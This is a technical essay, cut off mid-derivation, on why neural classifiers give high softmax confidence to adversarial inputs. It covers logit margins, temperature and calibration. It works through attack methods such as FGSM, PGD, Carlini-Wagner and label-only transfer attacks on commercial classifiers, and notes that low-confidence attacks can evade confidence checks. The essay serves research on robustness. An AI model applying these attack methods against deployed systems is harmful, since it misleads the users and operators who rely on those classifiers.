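# Softmax confidence on adversarial inputs: logits, normalisation and calibration

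## Classifiers, logits and adversarial inputs

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, using parameters learned from labelled examples. It usually also gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that its answer is right. Softmax, the function that produces this number, is the last step in the network and has no parameters of its own. In 2013 researchers reported that small, deliberate changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer, and the wrong answer often has a confidence close to 1. Some people have partly blamed softmax for this. Assessing that claim requires knowing what each part of the classifier does and what an attacker can change.

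### From pixels to confidence

A colour photograph of a cat in the format of CIFAR-10, a research collection of small images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a neural network receives the photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, the network has only three classes to choose from: cat, dog and fox. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs three raw scores, say 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 1.0 for fox. These scores are the inputs to softmax and are commonly called logits, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). A logit can be any real number, and its size alone means little. The logit margin, which is the largest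 logit minus the second largest, matters more. It is 2.0 for this photograph.

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit (giving 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7) and divides each result by their sum (64.7). The outputs are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, and the confidence, which is the softmax probability of the predicted class, is 84%. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it affects the confidence but never changes which class is predicted. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. However, the classifier is not necessarily right on 84% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 84%. A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is called calibrated.

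Training sets the weights. For each training image, it computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gave to the correct class. For the cat photograph, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the correct label were dog, it would be −ln 0.114, or 2.17.

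Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after the network's answer is right. Doubling all three logits, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence to 98% and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, although the network still answers "cat" and its answers on all other images stay the same too. On an image that the network gets wrong, the same doubling increases the loss (from 2.17 to 4.02 if the animal was a dog), so larger logits reduce the average loss only when the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, as large networks often do. Carlini and Wagner trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 98% accuracy and a loss of 0.05 on its training images, but 80% accuracy and a loss of 1.2 on unmodified validation images. If the correctly classified validation images also had a loss close to zero, the misclassified ones must have had an average loss of nearly 6, which corresponds to a probability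 of about 0.25% for the true class.

### What the attacker can change and know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described such inputs for image classifiers. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should output, such as "fox". In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.

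Researchers have mostly measured the size of a change to an image in three ways: the number of pixels that differ, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the largest change to any single value, called the L∞ distance. The perturbation budget, ε, limits this largest change, so any number of values in the image may each change by up to ε. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, lists the current standard budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps. The budget is a convention, meant to be small enough that a person would still see a cat, because otherwise "dog" might be a fair answer. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

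Changing each input value by only 8/255 can change a classifier's answer because the small effects add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose that the cat logit minus the dog logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values, with weights of average size 0.025. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction reduces this difference, it falls by 3,072 × 0.025 × 0.031, or about 2.4. The original margin was 2.0, so the answer changes from cat to dog. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

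Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and any defence. Evaluators make this strong assumption to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs, which can be labels alone or labels with confidences. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

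In a transferred attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on their own network and submits them to the target. This can work because examples that fool one model often fool another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google this way. They sent 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and crafted adversarial examples against the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of these examples and Google's misclassified 89%. Hiding the confidence scores would not have stopped the attack, because it used only the labels.

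Transferred attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training to make a CIFAR-10 network more robust, training it on adversarial examples generated during the process. The network's accuracy was 64% against black-box and transferred attacks but only 46% against a white-box attacker.

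### How the common attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

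Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. The method takes little computation, and it does not search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget. After each step, it moves any value outside the budget back to the edge, which is the "projection". Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do significantly better.

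*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), by contrast, has no fixed budget. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats this until the label changes. On two ImageNet networks, the resulting changes were on average less than a tenth the size of those required with FGSM.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner also looks for a small change, but as an explicit trade-off. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, and the penalty depends on the logits:

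$$f(x') = \max\bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\bigr).$$

*Z* stands for the logits and *t* for the class the attacker wants. When κ is zero, the penalty stops falling once the logit for *t* equals the largest logit among the other classes. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the logit for *t* exceeds that value by κ, so the attacker can set the logit margin for the wrong class.

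The confidence of an adversarial example depends a good deal on which attack produced it. At the boundary between two classes, their logits are equal, so neither can have a softmax probability above one half. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore causes a misclassification with low confidence. FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, and may move the image far into the wrong class's region, where confidence can be high.

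Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. The usual attack today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applied it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. One hardened ConvNeXt-S network fell from 75.0% accuracy on unaltered images to 56.1% under PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Another network in the paper scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. PGD on its own evidently misses some adversarial examples. Any robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

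### Correctness, confidence and distance

Three properties of a classifier's answer are easy to confuse: whether it is correct, how much confidence the classifier assigns to it, and how large a change to the input would flip it.

Softmax confidence depends only on the logits for a given input, while correctness depends on what the image shows, which the network has access to only through the pixels. A network can therefore be wrong with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 to attack a network for handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

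The distance to a different answer depends on something else again, namely how fast the logits change as the input moves. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derive a simple estimate by treating the logits as locally linear. The smallest per-pixel change that turns class *y* into class *j* is roughly

$$\varepsilon_L \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

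The numerator is the difference between the two logits. The denominator, the "gradient gap", is the sum, over all input values, of how strongly each one affects that difference. For the cat photograph, the gradient gap is 3,072 × 0.025, or 76.8. The table compares the original network with the version with doubled logits and with a flatter network, whose logits match the original's for this photograph but respond only a fifth as strongly to the pixels.

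| Network | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence | Gradient gap, cat against dog | Change that turns cat into dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 76.8 | 6.6/255 |
| Logits doubled | 8, 4, 2 | 98% | 153.6 | 6.6/255 |
| Flatter network | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 15.4 | 33/255 |

Doubling the logits raises the confidence but does not move the decision boundaries, because the gradients double as well. The flatter network has the same confidence as the original, but it takes a change five times as large to alter its prediction. The smallest change that alters a prediction may also lead to a class other than the runner-up in the softmax output. In the original network, the logit for "fox" is 3.0 below the logit for "cat", but if the gradient gap between them were 150, a change of about 5/255 would be enough to produce "fox", which is less than "dog" requires.

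The estimate is more reliable for some networks than for others. Shafahi and colleagues used it to predict the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255 and got 55.0%, against a measured 55.6% to 56.2%. For an adversarially trained digit classifier at the much larger budget of 0.3, they predicted 57%, but accuracy under attack was 95%. They call this a good ballpark figure, though the error seems too large for that. The estimate fails there because a linear approximation is inaccurate over so long a distance. Confidence and distance to the boundary are still separate quantities, because multiplying all logits by two changes the confidence of any classifier, linear or not, without moving any boundary.

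Researchers have not always distinguished between whether a label is right, how strongly the network favours it, and how small a change to the input would alter it. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) observes that researchers usually call an adversarial example "strong" when the attacked model gives it high confidence, although strength has no clear definition. In DeepFool, the measure is instead how small the change is. Unlike these researchers, an ordinary user has no original image to compare, does not know whether an attack took place, and often sees only the label and its confidence. When an attacker chose the input, which of the three things can the user infer from that confidence?

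## How softmax turns logit differences into probabilities

What a user can infer from a confidence depends first on which facts about the logits it preserves. For *K* classes with logits *z*₁ to *z*_K, softmax gives class *k* the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Softmax divides every logit by *T*, a positive number called the temperature, before exponentiating. *T* is usually 1, as it was for the cat photograph, where logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave a confidence of 84%.

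### Shifts, odds and temperature

Adding the same constant *c* to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^c, which cancels. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 therefore give the same 84% confidence as logits of 4, 2 and 1. A large logit does not by itself indicate high confidence, because only the differences between logits affect the output.

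A common shift does affect comparisons of raw scores between inputs. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) deals with programs that rank candidate diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A shift that affects all of one patient's candidates can move that patient up or down a list sorted by top score, but it does not change the margin between the two leading candidates. The paper adds that this is only algebra, so whether the margin is a good guide to correctness has to be measured.

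The odds between two classes depend on nothing except their own logits. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum, which leaves

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}.$$

For the photograph, the odds of cat against dog are *e*², or about 7.4 to 1. Each additional unit of difference between their logits multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, regardless of the other classes' logits. If the network had a fourth class, wolf, with a logit of 2.0, the probability of cat would fall from 84% to 76% and that of dog from 11% to 10%, but the odds between them would stay at 7.4 to 1. The logit margin would also stay at 2.0, so with more than two classes the margin alone does not determine the confidence.

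A temperature of *T* divides every difference between logits by *T*. Since *T* is positive, the logits keep their order and the predicted class cannot change, but the confidence can change substantially. At a temperature of 2, the cat's 84% becomes 63%, and at 10 it becomes 39%. At 0.5, which is the same as doubling the logits, it becomes 98%. As the temperature rises without bound, the output tends towards equal probabilities for all classes, and as it approaches zero, the probability of the class with the largest logit tends towards 1 (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*). Engineers often fit a temperature after training to bring a classifier's confidence into line with its accuracy, which stays fixed because the predicted classes don't change.

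### Confidence from the margin and the number of classes

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the largest exponential shows how the margin enters. If *z*₁ is the largest logit and the temperature is 1, the confidence is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_k)}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, and the confidence is exactly 1/(1 + e^−m), where *m* is the margin. With *K* classes, the runner-up still contributes e^−m. Each of the other classes has a logit no larger than the runner-up's, so it contributes something between zero and e^−m. The sum therefore lies between e^−m and (*K* − 1)e^−m, and

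$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

The confidence is close to the upper bound when all but two classes have negligible probability. It equals the lower bound when all classes except the most probable one are equally probable.

| Margin | Odds, first against second | Two live classes (upper bound) | Ten classes, nine tied (lower bound) | 1,000 classes, 999 tied (lower bound) |
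|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.881 | 0.451 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.953 | 0.691 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |

A margin of 5 can therefore give a confidence of 99% or of 13%. In the 13% case, the predicted class is 148 times as probable as any other class, but the 999 other classes together account for the remaining 87%.

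Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, derive these bounds with the temperature *T* included, then solve for *T* to find which temperatures would give an input a chosen confidence. With ten classes, a margin of 5 and a target of 80%, the temperature lies between 1.4 and 3.6. The largest logit alone would not narrow it down at all. Both ends of the interval are proportional to the margin, so a margin of 10 gives an interval twice as wide, from 2.8 to 7.2. This contradicts the paper's claim that the interval shrinks as the margin grows. At a fixed temperature, the range of possible confidences does shrink once the margin is large, as the bottom row of the table shows.

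### What counts as a small margin

Arguments against softmax usually start from the exponential. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made an early version of this argument in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributing confident errors to the "fast-growing exponential function", which lets small additions to the logits change the output substantially. One of their examples is a handwritten-digit classifier that had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise.

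In absolute terms, the claim is wrong. When one logit rises, the probability of its class rises at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter, so adding 0.1 to a logit changes that probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. A margin that is small in absolute terms also cannot give high confidence. By the upper bound, 99% confidence requires a margin of at least 4.6 and 99.9% requires at least 6.9, however many classes there are. The 91% confidence on random noise corresponds to a margin between 2.3 and 4.5, so the network gave its top digit at least 10 times the probability of the next.

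A margin can only be called small by comparison, most obviously with the other margins that the same network produces. The scale of these margins can vary greatly without affecting the network's answers. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a margin of 0.5, and hence a confidence of 62%. Multiplying all of the network's logits by ten raises the margin to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. As with the doubled logits in the cat example, the decision boundary does not move. The margin is still just as small relative to the network's other margins, because they have also grown tenfold.

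The choice of training loss alone can produce differences of about this size. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares predictive coding networks, which learn by reducing local prediction errors at each layer, under two losses. The average logit margin was 2.69 with cross-entropy and 0.49 with squared error, which is lowest when the output is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. By the upper bound, a margin of 2.69 allows a confidence of up to 94%, and a margin of 0.49 up to 62%. Yet softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, since the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.842 with cross-entropy and 0.836 with squared error. Anyone reading the confidences as probabilities would still have drawn very different conclusions about the two networks.

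Comparisons between inputs to a single network are safer because the scale is the same for all of them. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues compared each image's margin with the smallest change that took it to the decision boundary under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and found a correlation of 0.68. They call this strong, but in a linear fit the margin would account for a little under half of the variation in distance. Differences in how quickly the logits respond to the pixels could account for much of the rest.

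Softmax multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for each unit of logit difference, whether the network's margins are typically 0.5 or 15, and it cannot correct for that difference in scale. But cross-entropy training uses the same softmax, so the network could in principle learn logits of a suitable size. How large the logits actually become depends on training and can be measured.

### Margins measured in 2026

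Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, published a detailed set of margins for three residual networks, a common type of image classifier. They study a defence against people who copy a classifier by training their own on its output probabilities. The defence changes those probabilities slightly, and the margins determine how much it can change them before the predicted class changes. One of the three networks classifies Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

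| Dataset | Classes | 10th percentile of margin | Median margin | 90th percentile | Share of inputs with margin below 1 | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% | above 0.99999 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% | 0.9996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% | 0.994 |

A margin of 5 is low for the CIFAR-10 network, although it means a confidence of at least 94%. The margins also vary widely within each dataset. A tenth of the CIFAR-100 images have a margin of 0.7 or less, so the network's confidence on them cannot exceed 67%, and another tenth have a margin of 15 or more.

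The measured confidences are close to the upper bound. For the median CIFAR-100 image, all the classes other than the predicted one share a probability of about 0.006, and a margin of 5.5 would give the runner-up alone 0.004. The figures for the other two datasets show a similar ratio. The median margin and the median confidence may come from different images, but the agreement suggests that only a few classes receive non-negligible probability on a typical image, even when there are 200 classes. The thousand-way tie in the earlier table is possible but probably rare.

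A high temperature gives the other classes more probability. At a temperature of 4, the median confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.994 to 0.42. If the runner-up were the only other class, the median margin divided by 4 would still give a confidence of about 80%, so many other classes must have gained probability as well. The CIFAR-10 network has larger margins, so its median confidence fell to 0.42 only at a temperature of 10. The higher temperatures did not change any of the predicted classes in either network.

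Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that a model's quality, not its number of classes, determines how overconfident it is. They argue that the Tiny-ImageNet network has larger margins than the CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many classes, and that it started from a strong network already trained on ImageNet. This is plausible, but the three networks differ in dataset, depth and training, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

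Language models adapted for classification can have even larger margins. In *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the median margin in one training run was 22.1. They define the margin as the correct answer's logit minus the largest wrong-answer logit, so it is negative whenever the model is wrong. The ordinary logit margin is never negative, so its median must be at least as large. At a margin of 22.1, softmax gives the highest-scoring wrong answer a probability of about one in four billion.

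The model answered about 85% of the questions correctly. On the rest, its average confidence was 98.5% and its average loss was 17.7, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about two in a hundred million. Most of this excess confidence came from the scale of the logits. Adding a smaller model's logits to the model's own, with a fitted weight for each, cut the median margin from 22.1 to 3.8. The combination changed no more than 2.1% of the answers on any of the paper's six benchmarks. Fitting just a single temperature, which changes no answers, reduced the average loss on CommonsenseQA from 2.56 to 0.53.

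### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the cat photograph, these values are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. A training step moves against the gradient, so on this image it tends to raise the cat logit and lower the other two, even though the answer is already right. Softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only in the limit of infinite logits, so neither the gradient nor the loss reaches zero for finite logits.

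Once the network classifies every training image correctly, doubling the logits, as in the cat example, always lowers the total loss, so no finite set of logits minimises it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights, trained on data they can separate without error. They showed that under gradient descent, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

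A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Once the margins are large, the loss on an image is approximately e^−m, and so is its gradient. If *t* counts the training steps and constants are ignored, the margin grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = e^{-m}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m \approx \ln t.$$

The loss then falls as 1/*t*. The margin never stops growing, but its growth becomes extremely slow. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 148 times as many steps as reaching a margin of 5.

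As the weights grow, their direction also changes, unlike in the earlier example of pure multiplication. They turn towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes late training as a period in which the weights mostly grow while slowly rotating towards this boundary. Long training can therefore improve a classifier's answers while inflating their confidence. Soudry and colleagues observed both effects in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

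| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The last layer's weights kept growing after the training error had reached zero. Validation error fell throughout the epochs shown here, but validation loss more than doubled. The loss on misclassified images grows roughly in proportion to the logits, and this increase outweighs the small decreases on images that the network classifies correctly. Soudry and colleagues advise practitioners to watch the error and ignore the rising loss, because they say the model is not getting worse. This is sound advice for someone who uses only the labels, but the model is getting worse for someone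 who relies on its confidence, because it becomes more confident in its remaining errors.

The proof covers a deep network only if a single layer is learning and the pattern of active units has stopped changing. The CIFAR-10 network does not meet these conditions, so that run is only an illustration. The condition that the network fits its training data is easier to meet. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, trained residual networks on selected parts of CIFAR-10 and reached 99.97% accuracy on the training images but only 48% on test images. Training favours larger logits in such a network, even though about half of its answers on new images are wrong.

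The logit margin stops growing when the training data contain examples that the network cannot classify correctly. Suppose the same image appears a hundred times, labelled "cat" 99 times and "dog" once. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 99%, which is a margin of 4.6 if only these two classes have non-negligible probability. A larger margin would raise the loss on the "dog" label by more than it lowers the total loss on the 99 "cat" labels. Minimising cross-entropy therefore gives the correct confidence, and the logits stay finite. Most training sets contain no such conflicts, so they don't limit the margin in this way.

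Two recent papers support this account. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) studies small arithmetic tasks on which networks develop extremely low losses and very large logits, and names ease of overfitting as one of the two main causes. When the researchers encoded the numbers more compactly, the networks could no longer overfit, and they generalised without regularisation. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) uses a training method that limits the size of the logits. Its classifier reaches an answer over several steps, with the same weights at each step, and the score includes the early steps, when the evidence is still ambiguous. Very large logits would produce confident mistakes at those steps, and the penalty would eventually exceed any gain on the later ones, so the best scale is finite. Label smoothing, a much older technique, has a similar effect because it replaces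 the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, which a finite margin can match exactly.

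## Why adversarial inputs can receive high confidence

Many networks give ordinary images large logit margins, so an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer must cancel the margin for the right class and then build a new one for a wrong class, using changes that a person can barely see. The usual explanation has four parts: many small pixel changes add up to a large change in the logits, the attack's loss keeps rising after the predicted class has changed, softmax exponentiates the resulting difference, and training constrains confidence only on inputs like the training data. Some researchers add that the probabilities must sum to one even when no class fits the input.

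### Many small changes and one large shift

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and its margin is a weighted sum of the input values. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, so it has 150,528 values. The two classes' weights differ by 0.01 on average, ignoring signs. The classifier gives the right class a confidence of 95%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. If the attacker moves every value by 1/255 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by

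$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

The margin for the right class is now −2.96, so the classifier assigns 95% confidence to the wrong class. A step of 2/255 lowers the margin by 11.8 and raises the confidence in the wrong class to 99.99%. Random changes of 1/255 would typically shift the margin by about 0.015.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalise this to a shift of ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of input values, *m* is the average absolute weight and ε is the step size. Since ε does not depend on *n*, the shift can grow with *n*.

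A higher resolution does not by itself make a classifier more vulnerable, though. If every pixel became four identical pixels and every weight shrank to a quarter, the logits for every image would stay the same, and so would the largest shift within the budget. Vulnerability depends on the ratio of the sum of the absolute weights to the margins on ordinary images, and this ratio can be small. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) mention a related objection to the linear explanation, that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples.

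Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst change within the budget. Under the same attack, a linear classifier for all ten digits, with softmax as its last step, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper digit network mentioned earlier made fewer mistakes, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Accumulation alone can therefore produce fairly confident errors, as in the linear model, and the deeper network's logits made its errors more confident still.

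The best-known example of a confident error is a photograph of a panda from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single FGSM step of about one unit on the 8-bit colour scale, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, figures that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats. The gibbon logit therefore rose by at least 5.3 relative to the panda logit, close to the 5.9 in the linear example. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that such a jump can happen. The network's confidence on this image was also low to begin with.

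### Whether deep networks are linear enough

Most image classifiers contain ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A network of ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. The accumulation argument works best if the attack stays within one region, or if the slope changes little between regions.

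Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. Their method finds every point where a network's slope changes along a straight line between two inputs, and these points divide the line into linear regions. They applied it to the line from an image to a misclassified FGSM copy. The line crossed many regions, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation requires both images to lie in the same one. In one set of ordinary networks, the median density of regions was 1.36 times that along a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

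This seems too strong to me as a verdict on accumulation, as opposed to linearity.

The change in the margin over a straight path equals the length of the path times the average slope in that direction. Individual components of the gradient can vary widely while this average stays steeply negative. FGSM changed the predicted class on these images using only the gradient at the starting point, so that gradient must have been a useful guide. However, the results do rule out predicting the exact effect of a 2/255 step on a deep network by doubling the effect of a 1/255 step.

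Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in the input. These networks are more linear than ordinary ones but also more robust, so it is misleading to blame ordinary networks' vulnerability on too much linearity. The slope's steepness matters more, as with the flatter network in the earlier cat example.

Even untrained networks can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step of suitable size, much smaller than the input, reverses the sign of the output in fully connected networks with random weights. The theorem covers only the sign, and an output can change sign while staying close to zero, so the result helps explain why attackers find wrong answers so easily but not why those answers receive high confidence.

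### Attacks that continue past the boundary

How far the margin moves after the label has changed depends on the attacker's objective. FGSM and untargeted PGD usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss for the right class. With two classes and a margin of *m* for the right class, the loss and its slope are

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The slope is the probability of the wrong class, so it increases as the attack succeeds. The table shows the linear example at increasing step sizes.

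| Change to each value | Margin for the right class | Predicted class and confidence | Loss | Rise in loss per unit of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | Right, 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5/255 | −0.01 | Wrong, 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1/255 | −2.96 | Wrong, 95% | 3.01 | 0.95 |
| 2/255 | −8.86 | Wrong, 99.99% | 8.86 | 1.00 |

This loss keeps increasing past the boundary, so maximising it favours moving the input further into the wrong class. At 95% confidence in the wrong class, each unit of margin adds about twice as much to the loss as it does at the boundary.

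In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, and the gradient shrinks as that class's probability approaches 1. The attack can still continue, because FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so their step size does not depend on its magnitude. Ozbulak and colleagues call the results of such continued attacks "over-optimized".

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how confident networks are on images attacked with 80 steps of PGD. Average confidence was at least 99.9% on all four datasets, including CIFAR-100, where it had been 75.1% before the attack. The perturbation budgets were large, at 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for the other datasets. The latter is about three times the current standard for CIFAR-10, and a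 large budget allows the attack to move an image well past the decision boundary.

With a smaller budget, the same kind of attack can lower the average confidence. When Li and colleagues applied FGSM to handwritten digits with increasing budgets, the average confidence first fell as the right classes lost probability. It rose slightly at a budget of about 0.14, when the wrong classes began to gain more probability than the right ones were losing. The average can hide differences between images, because at any given budget some have only just reached the decision boundary while others are far beyond it.

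DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ set to zero look for the smallest change, so they stop near the boundary. In the linear example, if all the weights have the same size, changing half of the values by 1/255 can produce the wrong answer with 50.2% confidence. With more than two classes, confidence at the boundary can fall below 50% because the other classes also receive some of the probability.

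Experiments on text also show that an attack can succeed without raising confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, used a word-replacement attack on a film-review classifier. Its mean confidence was 97% on the original reviews and 86% on the adversarial examples. Confidence on the adversarial examples may have stayed well above 50% because the attacker can only replace whole words, and so cannot make arbitrarily small changes.

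Overconfidence is typical of attacks that maximise the loss with a larger perturbation budget than they need to change the label, and of attacks that demand a large margin. Carlini and Wagner, for example, made high-confidence adversarial examples to test whether they would transfer from one network to another. An attacker who only needs a wrong label can leave the confidence near one half, and a user who looks for suspiciously high confidence would miss the attack.

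### Inputs unlike the training data

Adversarial inputs can receive high confidence because ordinary training does not require the network's confidence to fall quickly as the input moves away from real images. The cross-entropy loss is a sum over the training images, with no term for an image that differs from one of them by 8/255, or for random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but standard training does not encourage it to learn one.

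Hein and colleagues proved what happens very far from the training data. Take almost any input *x* and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. The scaled input must therefore eventually reach a region that it never leaves. In this region, the difference between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is

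$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

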